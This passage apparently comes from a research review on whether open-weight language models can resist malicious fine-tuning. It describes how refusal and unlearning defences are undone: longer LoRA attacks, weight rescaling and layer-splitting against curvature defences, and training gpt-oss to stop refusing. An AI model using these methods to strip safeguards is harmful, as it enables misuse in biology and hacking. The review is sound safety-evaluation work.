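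They then tested two defences against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data of which only 2% was harmful, and tuned the defences' settings against it. One of them, Booster, trains a model so that a simulated harmful step makes little progress. With tuning, Booster reduced the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, the score still ended at 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences. Booster therefore works against a very limited attack, and a paper that tested only that attack could truthfully report a large improvement.

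Larger models were no harder to attack in a preliminary test. Harmful LoRA fine-tuning with 64 examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

TamperBench's results are about refusal in models whose knowledge had not been removed. The evidence on removed knowledge comes from the WMDP experiments above, which cover fewer models but suggest the same conclusion.

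### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack method fixed and varied its length. They applied six defences to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs at three learning rates. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each of the 72 runs.

They expected resistance to fade because each of the fifteen defences they surveyed prepares the model for a limited attacker. Some train the model to keep refusing after small changes to its weights or activations. Others, including TAR, simulate a short attack, and a third group, including SEAM, ties harmful learning to a loss of general ability. Nothing enforces any of this after release, so enough training can move the weights out of the region that the defence prepared for.

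All 72 models were more harmful at the end of fine-tuning than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale, though the smallest increase was only 0.022. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first of three passes over the data, as it did without a defence, so the defences would not have delayed attackers much.

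Only one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout, and only on one model. VAA trains a model to keep its safe behaviour when its weights change slightly, and Zephyr-7B's harmfulness stayed below 0.07 with it. However, the defended Zephyr started with 42.5% accuracy on the tests of general ability, compared with 66.4% for the undefended one, so VAA may have worked partly by damaging the model. On Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose as high as 0.363 with VAA, but general accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, so an attacker would have gained little from that model.

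Each run used a single random seed and the same harmful dataset. The attack was also limited in length, so nobody knows whether VAA would survive a longer one. Zloczower and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack succeeds more often, a check that Carlini and co-authors proposed in 2019 for other kinds of attack. If the success rate rises, the evaluator stopped too early.

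### A defence that simulates longer attacks

If short simulated attacks give short-lived protection, one remedy is to simulate longer ones. TAR runs new attacks in every round, which takes a lot of compute as the attacks get longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* introduces PATCHER, which uses each simulated attack many times. PATCHER fine-tunes the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with and without δ added to its weights, and repeats the cycle 15 times. In the main experiments, this took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long with the two stages running in parallel.

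The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and the 2,000-step attack described above. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench's harmful requests that the model answered harmfully after the attack. PATCHER's training used harmful examples from BeaverTails, though not the same ones as the attack.

| Source of the attacker's harmful data | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
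| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER offers real protection against attack data like the data it trained on. On this benchmark, an attacker using the public Toxic-DPO dataset would have got past it almost as often as past ordinary safety training, but PATCHER kept a clearer lead against the same data on the other two benchmarks. Its protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. TAR did worse here than ordinary safety training, which may reflect poor transfer to a small model more than a general weakness of the method.

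The length of the simulated attack clearly matters. With 50 steps PATCHER gave no robust protection, between 50 and 300 steps it improved quickly, and after that the gains diminished. The paper's theory suggests why length cannot solve the whole problem. Let T be the number of steps in the real attack and S the number in the simulated one, with S no larger than T. The relative error in the gradient that the defender trains on is then at most about

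η · (a·T + b·(T − S))

where η is the learning rate, assumed small, and a and b are constants. A longer simulation shrinks the second term, but the first still grows with T, which the attacker chooses after release. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a long attack will succeed. It does mean that the theory promises less and less protection as the attack gets longer.

### Slowing down the attacker's training

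Instead of simulating attackers, a developer could try to make the released weights inherently slow to train. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues start from a standard result in optimisation. For a smooth, bowl-shaped (convex) loss, the best general method that uses only gradients gets within ε of the minimum in about

√(2L·d²/ε) steps

where L is the loss's maximum curvature and d is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants. A developer could try to increase d, but the weights of a pretrained model are usually already close to good weights for a new task. It might also look for a dead end in the loss landscape where training gets stuck, but such places are rare and hard to find. That leaves L.

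A model with two weights, u and v, shows how curvature slows training. Let the loss be

½ · (10,000u² + (v − 1)²)

and suppose the developer releases it with v = 0 and u slightly off zero. The attacker only needs to move v to 1. Without the first term, one gradient step of size 1 would do it. With it, any step size above 0.0002 makes u overshoot by more each time, and training blows up. At a safe step size of 0.0001, v needs about 46,000 steps to cover 99% of the distance.

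An attacker who understands the trick can get around it by defining w = 100u and training w instead of u. The loss then becomes ½ · (w² + (v − 1)²), and one step of size 1 is enough again.

SpecDef, the defence described in the previous section, adds curvature of this kind to a real network. It multiplies the 25 largest singular values of each altered matrix (the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs in particular directions) by a number α, which sets the defence's strength. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues applied it to five layers of an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B with α = 10,000. They counted the model as broken once its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had doubled. At every learning rate they tried, this happened after about ten steps of relearning, with the model's biology score still around 20%. Relearning with three optimisers that adjust to curvature also failed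 when α was large enough.

Undoing SpecDef can be as simple as multiplying the layer that cancels the stretching back into its neighbour, a weakness that the researchers acknowledge. They also prove that hiding the extra layer would not be enough. An attacker can split a matrix that stretches by a factor M into k layers that each stretch by only M^(1/k), without changing the output. In an experiment with one altered layer, they found how many layers an attacker had to add before training worked again:

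| Defender's multiplier α | Layers the attacker added | Approximate stretch per layer | Steps to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 316 | 130 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 | 178 | 30 |

With one layer fewer, each attack failed. Raising α by a factor of 10,000 therefore cost the attacker only two extra layers.

The attack takes more memory and time when the developer alters every layer. On a model with 360 million parameters and α = 10,000,000, the attacker had to make the protected model about ten times larger. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. On a frontier model, such increases would be a serious obstacle for someone with one graphics card, but much less so for a well-funded group.

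The theorem applies to more than SpecDef. Under assumptions that standard networks roughly satisfy, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, and the splitting attack works on any defence that changes them this way. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of training cannot provide a security guarantee, although it may prevent accidental damage to safeguards and deter people with little skill or money. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

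### Budgets and safety margins

Passing a tamper-resistance test shows only that a model withstood the attacks the testers tried. No theorem yet gives a useful lower bound on the resources needed to restore a capability in a full-sized language model by any attack, and the results above show how easily a new learning rate or dataset can change a test's outcome.

A defender of such tests could reply that security engineers routinely accept this limitation. A burglar-resistant safe is rated by how many minutes it withstands skilled people with specified tools, and nobody takes the rating to mean that the safe can't be opened. Cryptographers choose key lengths that make the best known attack infeasible, usually without a proof that no better attack exists. An AI developer could likewise state an attack budget, show that the model withstands it, and add a margin for undiscovered attacks.

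This is a good reply, and a safety case with a stated budget is much better than one that just calls a capability removed. But the comparison with safes is weak in one respect. A safe only has to hold until the guards arrive, and a burglar who opens one must start again on the next. Nobody will interrupt an attacker working on published weights, and one who succeeds can give everyone the result.

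It is also hard to say how large the margin should be. Cryptographers can draw on decades of public attempts to break their main ciphers, but the record for fine-tuning defences is short and discouraging. TAR's first version reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues later defeated it in 66. A margin that covered this gap would have had to be about 75-fold, though the figure is rough because the two experiments used different versions of Llama and different training options. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues that describes a similar pattern, in which papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps but independent testing supports only several hundred.

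A developer who relies on a stated budget should therefore report the best attack instead of the average, and let outside testers search over data, learning rates and methods. The testers should extend the attack until the score stops rising, and run the same attacks on an undefended model. Even then, the margin would rest on attacks having failed so far, which is weak evidence because earlier defences have been broken so often. The margin would be easier to justify if the developer could explain why recovery must take extensive fine-tuning, for example because the attacker would have to teach the model the subject from scratch.

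## What models trained without the dangerous material show about the criteria

A developer who filters the training data can explain why the model lacks dangerous knowledge, because they at least know what it was trained on. Filtering removes the material before training starts, so the model never learns it. Unlearning has to find knowledge spread through a trained network, and nobody knows where it is stored.

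If the filter caught everything, the released model would itself be the never-trained reference, and the cost ratio R would be 1 by definition. Filtered models are therefore also useful for judging the tests, because they show what a probe, a red team or a fine-tuning attack finds when the knowledge is absent, or as close to absent as anyone has managed. If such a model fails a test, the test is probably detecting something other than leftover knowledge.

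### A two-stage filter

O'Brien and colleagues built the best-known filter of this kind. They had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents that the makers of WMDP had collected on its biology subjects. Any training document with at least two of those terms went to a small classifier, which scored it and removed it if the score was above a threshold. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

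A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. This removed plenty of harmless biology, but the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On the repaired WMDP questions that show the model one answer at a time, the filtered models scored about what random guessing would.

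### The filtered models on the four tests

Probes can succeed on a model that was never trained on the dangerous material. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They then trained linear probes on the models' attention weights to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. On viral proteins, the probe's precision was only 2.8 percentage points lower for the largest filtered model than for the unfiltered one. The filtered model had presumably learned about folding from the non-viral proteins.

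Elicitation produced a similar false alarm. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations that would make their models answer 32 held-out questions correctly. This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the models saw each answer separately. The researchers therefore suspect the attack found general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. A red team that scored only multiple-choice answers could have reported a hidden capability that the models probably didn't have.

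The filtered models were vulnerable when the attacker supplied the facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit-breaking, which scrambles the model's activations on the dangerous subject, stopped the models from using the abstract. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts, no defence or combination of defences stopped the models from using them.

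Answers copied from the prompt don't show that the filtering failed. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can combine ten papers and explain them to a beginner. Their multiple-choice test didn't measure that ability.

Harmless fine-tuning distinguished filtering from circuit-breaking more clearly. After training on Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Models can't learn virology from text about unrelated subjects, so the circuit-broken models must have retained that knowledge. Such fine-tuning is a milder attack than Deeb and Roger's relearning test, which trains models on facts from the same subject.

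O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, but many of the resulting models scored higher on WMDP than before. False documents can't have taught them the correct answers, so the researchers suspect that exposure to biology-like text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. A relearning test that trains on real biology could raise scores in the same way.

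Filtering became known for its results on the tamper-resistance test. The researchers fine-tuned each model on WMDP's collection of biology papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, training all the weights in two runs and a small set of added weights in two others. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had.

"Resistant up to 10,000 steps" also means that the resistance has a limit. Maiwald and colleagues describe the same experiment as showing that up to 10,000 steps restore the lost performance. They read the 17 hours on two H200 chips mentioned earlier as covering all four runs, so they estimate that one run takes about 10 chip-hours, or $50.

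O'Brien and colleagues concede that this much fine-tuning is "not a very large amount", and they expect the obstacle to be the data. Anyone able to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for little extra money. But the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to build, and truly dangerous documents might be harder to collect than these harmless substitutes. Nobody yet knows how good the attacker's documents need to be. If published papers are enough, someone who can search the literature may get most of the data almost free.

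The filtered model may meet the definition of removal even though teaching it the subject costs only about $50 in compute. This makes it one of the hard cases from the relearning section.

### Rescaling the filtered model

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the claim that attacks on the filtered models were slow because the models lacked the relevant knowledge. As in their BERT-Tiny experiment, they multiplied each attention head's query weights by a number α and divided its key weights by α, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

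The rescaling does change how the model trains. Suppose that the slope of the loss with respect to a query weight is g. After the weight is multiplied by α, the slope becomes g/α. A gradient step of size η then moves the rescaled weight by ηg/α, which in the original units is

ηg/α²

With α = 8, the query weights train 64 times more slowly and the key weights 64 times faster. Under plain gradient descent, rescaling by 8 therefore has the same effect as using a different learning rate for each set of weights.

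The researchers took the published models, filtered and unfiltered, and trained each on 1,173 of the public WMDP biology questions. They kept 100 questions back for testing. The table gives averages over three runs after 293 steps, and the median number of steps to reach 60% on the training questions:

| Model | α | Training questions | Held-out questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
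| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up on the training questions. It also slowed the unfiltered model until that model looked more resistant than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on the dangerous material. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the reported tamper resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model".

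That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment compared the filtered model at α = 8 with an unfiltered model at α = 1 and never ran the unfiltered model at α = 8. Rescaling might have made the unfiltered model faster too, and the gap would then have reappeared. As argued in the relearning section, R is meaningful only if the search for fast attacks is equally thorough for both models.

The attack was also very different from the original one. It lasted 293 steps instead of 10,000, used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate, and trained on exam questions instead of scientific papers. A model can raise its score on questions it has just trained on without learning anything that helps it answer others, so the held-out column matters more. In that column, the filtered model still trailed, 54.0% to 60.0%. But that is a difference of six questions, and all three runs used the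 same 100, so they can't show whether a different 100 would give the same result. The filtered model's 8.7-point gain from rescaling is almost as uncertain.

Elsewhere the paper is more careful, limiting its conclusion to these runs and this budget. It says filtering can still be useful, even though the absence of information can't by itself certify slow recovery. O'Brien and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply.

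The challenge does show that a developer could get a better result on a fixed fine-tuning test without removing any knowledge, by multiplying some weights by a constant before release. An attacker could reverse the scaling in one pass over the weights. The original study is vulnerable to this objection because its fine-tuning attacks used one learning rate. Its result would be more convincing after a search over learning rates, optimisers and rescalings on both models.

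The held-out scores also contain a warning about the relearning test. Training on some WMDP questions and testing on others is close to what Deeb and Roger did, though without their effort to remove related questions. Their recovery rate divides the treated model's held-out score by the original model's after the same training. For the filtered model, that gives

without rescaling: 45.3 / 60.0 ≈ 76%

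with rescaling: 54.0 / 60.0 = 90%

Deeb and Roger counted rates of 88% and above as evidence that unlearning had failed. Here a model trained without the material gets 90%. Some relevant documents may have slipped past the filter, and the unfiltered model was weak, which inflates the ratio. But just picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full public benchmark, about what the filtered model scored without rescaling. A relearning score can therefore be this high even when little or no knowledge survived.

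### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is imprecise, because a page about something else may contain two useful sentences on the dangerous subject, and a flagged paper may be mostly harmless. Language models can learn from such fragments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted it.

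They therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. One version of the method let the model read those tokens but didn't train it to predict them, and the other replaced them with a blank marker. When both kinds of filtering reduced medical ability by the same amount, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

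They measured the effect of filtering by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. Matching a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with medical tokens blanked out would take one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train that model. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing.

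The 7,000-fold figure measures how little the model learned, not how long an attacker would need to teach it. A later experiment found a much less impressive result for the time an attacker would need.

### Training against the subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the same medical stand-in and measured recovery directly. They removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They call this suppression, but this report uses that word for hiding knowledge a model already has, and their model had mostly never learned the medical knowledge.

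An attacker then fine-tuned each model on medical articles from PubMed until it predicted new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took. For each model, the researchers used the learning rate and schedule that reached this level fastest.

| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
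| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovery took only about twice as much training after token filtering as after document filtering. The difference between the two methods in Rathi and Radford's experiment was more than 200-fold when measured by what the model had learned. The models and filters weren't identical, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that how little a model knows is a poor guide to how much training it would need to learn the missing material.

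DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, and at the largest size it needed 20 times as many tokens. It reduced general ability only slightly, raising loss on ordinary text by 0.01 compared with the unfiltered model, though it raised loss on biology questions by 0.59.

If document filtering stands in for the never-trained reference, DETER has an R of about 20, so the extra steps must have left the weights in a state from which medicine is slow to learn. This resistance may be a real advantage, but a rescaling or a better optimiser might undo it. Glarou and Jaggi say they did not test modifications exhaustively, and that every model reached the target within their attack budget. Even 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

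#### Why 0.10 million and 305 million are not rival estimates

Document filtering seems to have held for 305 million tokens in one study and given way after 0.10 million in the other. The two figures measure different things:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Subject removed | Biology related to weapons | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
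| Training data | 550 billion tokens | About 20 billion tokens |
| Measure | Questions answered correctly | Loss on new PubMed text |
| What the figure marks | The full length of the attack | The point where the model matches an unfiltered one |
| Learning rate | One | The fastest found |

The choice of measure probably matters most. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes very little text, but answering a question about a particular virus requires the specific fact. The target was also easier to reach in the smaller study, because a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens learns little medicine even from unfiltered data.

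When the researchers kept fine-tuning well past that target, the largest DETER model was still worse at medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, but it was no longer worse than the model with token filtering. A safety case that included only the PubMed figures would not show this change.

A developer therefore can't quote either number as the effort needed to undo data filtering in general. That effort depends on the model, subject, threshold and attack, so the developer has to measure it again for each release's safety case.

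### Copying behaviour into a fresh model

Filtering has to happen before training, which is a problem for a developer who has already spent heavily on a model. Bruce Lee and co-authors proposed a way around this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They first apply ordinary unlearning, which stops the model from showing the knowledge in its behaviour but leaves much of it in the weights. They then train a new model from scratch to imitate the unlearned one.

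The new model learns from the old model's outputs and never receives its weights, so it should not acquire any knowledge that those outputs don't reveal. According to Rathi and Radford, the new model can match one trained only on harmless data.

Distillation turns a model that passes only tests of behaviour into one that might pass the relearning test. This works only if the unlearned model's outputs contain no trace of the knowledge, and those outputs include a probability for every possible next word, not just the word it picks. Distillation also requires a new round of training. O'Brien and colleagues call the distillation work a proof of concept, since it covered models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps. They attacked their own filtered models for about 10,000 steps, and a developer releasing a distilled model would need to test it at least as hard.

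### Skills that grow out of permitted data

Filtering training data works best when the dangerous capability consists of facts that appear in few documents. Casper and colleagues find that removing a whole scientific field can give durable protection, but removing toxic text or a narrow scientific topic has not. They also find that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the different results. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or compliant, but it can't state a specific scientific fact that was absent from its training data and that it can't infer.

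Hacking is difficult to filter out of training data because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. People looking for a flaw to exploit and people looking for one to fix both read code, guess where it will break and test the guess. A filter could remove exploit code and attack guides, but a strong programmer who had never read them could work out much of what they contain, and a model might too. A broader filter would also remove the model's ability to do security work, and perhaps much of the coding ability that makes it worth releasing.

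The medical experiments give some idea of how much filtering harms related skills. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering raised loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and only 0.03 on general ones. Token filtering raised these losses by 3.04, 1.01 and 0.12. Hacking is probably closer to programming than medicine is to biology, so filtering out hacking material could harm programming more than filtering out medicine harmed biology. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive security as an open question, and the experiments described here were all on biology or medicine.

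When skills are entangled, a model can also count as free of a capability even though it would be easy to teach it that capability. A model that codes well but was never trained on text about attacks may learn to hack after very little fine-tuning, and its never-trained reference would learn just as fast.

#### Protein and genome models

Developers of models trained on biological sequences usually publish the weights, and they have tended to filter the training data as a safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

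Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well the effect of such a filter lasts. They trained versions of the protein model ESM-2, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and had almost no effect on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral sequences grew with model size, because larger unfiltered models had learned more about viruses.

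The effect of filtering was uneven. On one task, predicting how a mutation changes what a protein does, the filtered 3-billion-parameter model did much worse for the retrovirus family, with the correlation between predicted and measured effects falling by 0.34. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.02. The model had trained on no influenza proteins, yet it predicted the effects of their mutations almost as well as a model that had, apparently because it had learned enough from other proteins.

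Where filtering did reduce performance, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored it. Fine-tuning the largest model to predict viral sequences as well as its unfiltered version took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Recovering the ability to predict mutations took about a third as much computing. Fine-tuning slightly reduced the model's performance on other proteins, but by far less than it improved performance on viral ones.

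The data bottleneck that O'Brien and colleagues hope for is much weaker here. The missing proteins came from UniRef50, a standard public collection, and an attacker wouldn't need an expert to write or select documents. Some people would still lack the skill to fine-tune a model.

In 2025, Black and co-authors fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes that its developers had excluded from the training data. Maiwald and colleagues report that this improved some of the model's potentially dangerous capabilities, but that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. The fine-tuning may have restored everything the filter took away or only a small part of it. To find out, someone would have to train a second Evo 2 with the viral genomes included in its training data, which is the model the developers had tried to avoid creating.

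## Measuring the worst case instead of proving removal

A developer can decide whether to release a model's weights without establishing that dangerous knowledge is gone. It uses training to make its own model as dangerous as it can, measures the capability the model reaches, and publishes the original weights if that capability is low enough. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning.

"Low enough" can mean two things. As in the section on tamper resistance, let C(B) be the highest score that any attack within budget B can reach. The developer can make an absolute claim or a marginal one:

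absolute: C_new(B) < H

marginal: C_new(B) − C_old(B) ≤ δ

H is the level at which the capability becomes dangerous, C_old(B) is the level the same budget reaches with the best open model already available, and δ is an increase the developer considers negligible. The marginal claim uses test scores as a proxy for marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do.

Neither claim requires the developer to have removed anything. A model could retain every fact about virology it read and still pass because it is too weak to use them, while a well-filtered model could fail because it reasons well and can look up the facts it lacks. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered questions from abstracts in the prompt. A worst-case test would count those answers, even though they were not evidence that filtering had failed. The developer also doesn't need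 a never-trained reference, which nobody has for Evo 2.

An inability argument needs the model to fail even after fine-tuning, and this test checks that directly. Tse and colleagues call it a necessary step for open-weight release. Like a red team's best score, the score that the developer's attack reaches is only a lower bound on C(B), though usually a higher one than prompting gives. Tse and colleagues are therefore not quite right to write that simulated attacks give upper bounds on a model's worst-case behaviour.

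### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and released it that August. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI attacked the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. They assume an attacker who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning infrastructure, can collect data on the dangerous subject and can spend roughly a million dollars or more on computing. This attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The assumed budget is at least 20,000 times the roughly $50 that Maiwald and colleagues estimated for one attack on the filtered models.

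The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. It kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

For biology, the researchers also trained gpt-oss to search the web while reasoning, because OpenAI had already found that browsing substantially raises scores on biological-risk tests. The training questions came from internal datasets and public ones, including WMDP's biology and chemistry sets. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. The researchers therefore had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

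They compared the result with o3 and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
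| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in protocols that experts wrote from their own lab work | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Clearly higher |

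*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports a 1.2-point deficit on tacit knowledge. That figure probably applies to another version of gpt-oss, since Wallace and colleagues worked with a near-final checkpoint.

On Gryphon, the safety-trained model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored above the expert baseline. An evaluator who tested only the published version would have recorded no capability. The fine-tuned model fell short of the experts at debugging protocols, even with the extra training data.

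SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

OpenAI used a much weaker attack on the rival models than on gpt-oss. It did not fine-tune them, and when they refused the Gryphon questions, it used jailbreak prompts and repeated sampling to get answers. Its scores for the rivals therefore understate C_old(B), what an attacker with the same budget could get from them. This overstates how much capability gpt-oss added, so the error is on the cautious side.

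#### Hacking

The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string. It had a terminal with hacking tools and a web browser, and the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Training raised the model's score on these by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints.

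The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and several ways of using repeated attempts, none of which added more than four percentage points. They estimated from the trend that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of software might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

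In biology, most of the improvement came from ending refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped much with hacking, because the original model never refused the tasks and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up on promising approaches. Fine-tuning on hacking puzzles did little to fix these weaknesses in carrying out long tasks.

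#### Filtered data that made no visible difference

OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the model's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To test the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two performed about equally well on biology.

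A claim of removal based on this filter would have failed, but the release didn't depend on such a claim. Halving some datasets is much milder than the filter O'Brien and colleagues used, so the result is only weak evidence about thorough filtering. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if removing biology data made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by adding it back. They didn't test this, and they list further pretraining on the filtered-out documents as one way their attack could have been stronger.

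#### The outside review and the decision

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. The review led OpenAI to add the training data on faulty protocols, fix a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and rerun the test. METR was not asked to judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

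METR also asked for clear criteria for "High", the level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI placed the fine-tuned model below High, but not what thresholds it used.

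The margin in biology may have been small. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. A modest improvement in protocol debugging might have changed the verdict.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and their results contributed to the decision to release it. Their work is still a useful example in 2026 of how to run the test, but it compared a 2025 model with other 2025 models, so the scores don't show what an attacker could do with a current open model.

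### Inkling and other releases in 2026

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, released the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and accepts text, images and audio. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published two weeks later, describes three kinds of testing.

The company's own evaluations covered weapons and hacking, broader misuse, including when the model uses tools, and harmful prompts in 17 languages across text, images and audio. In each case, Inkling's results were in line with those of other open models. Four outside organisations also had early access. FAR.AI tried to elicit weapons and hacking capabilities, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users.

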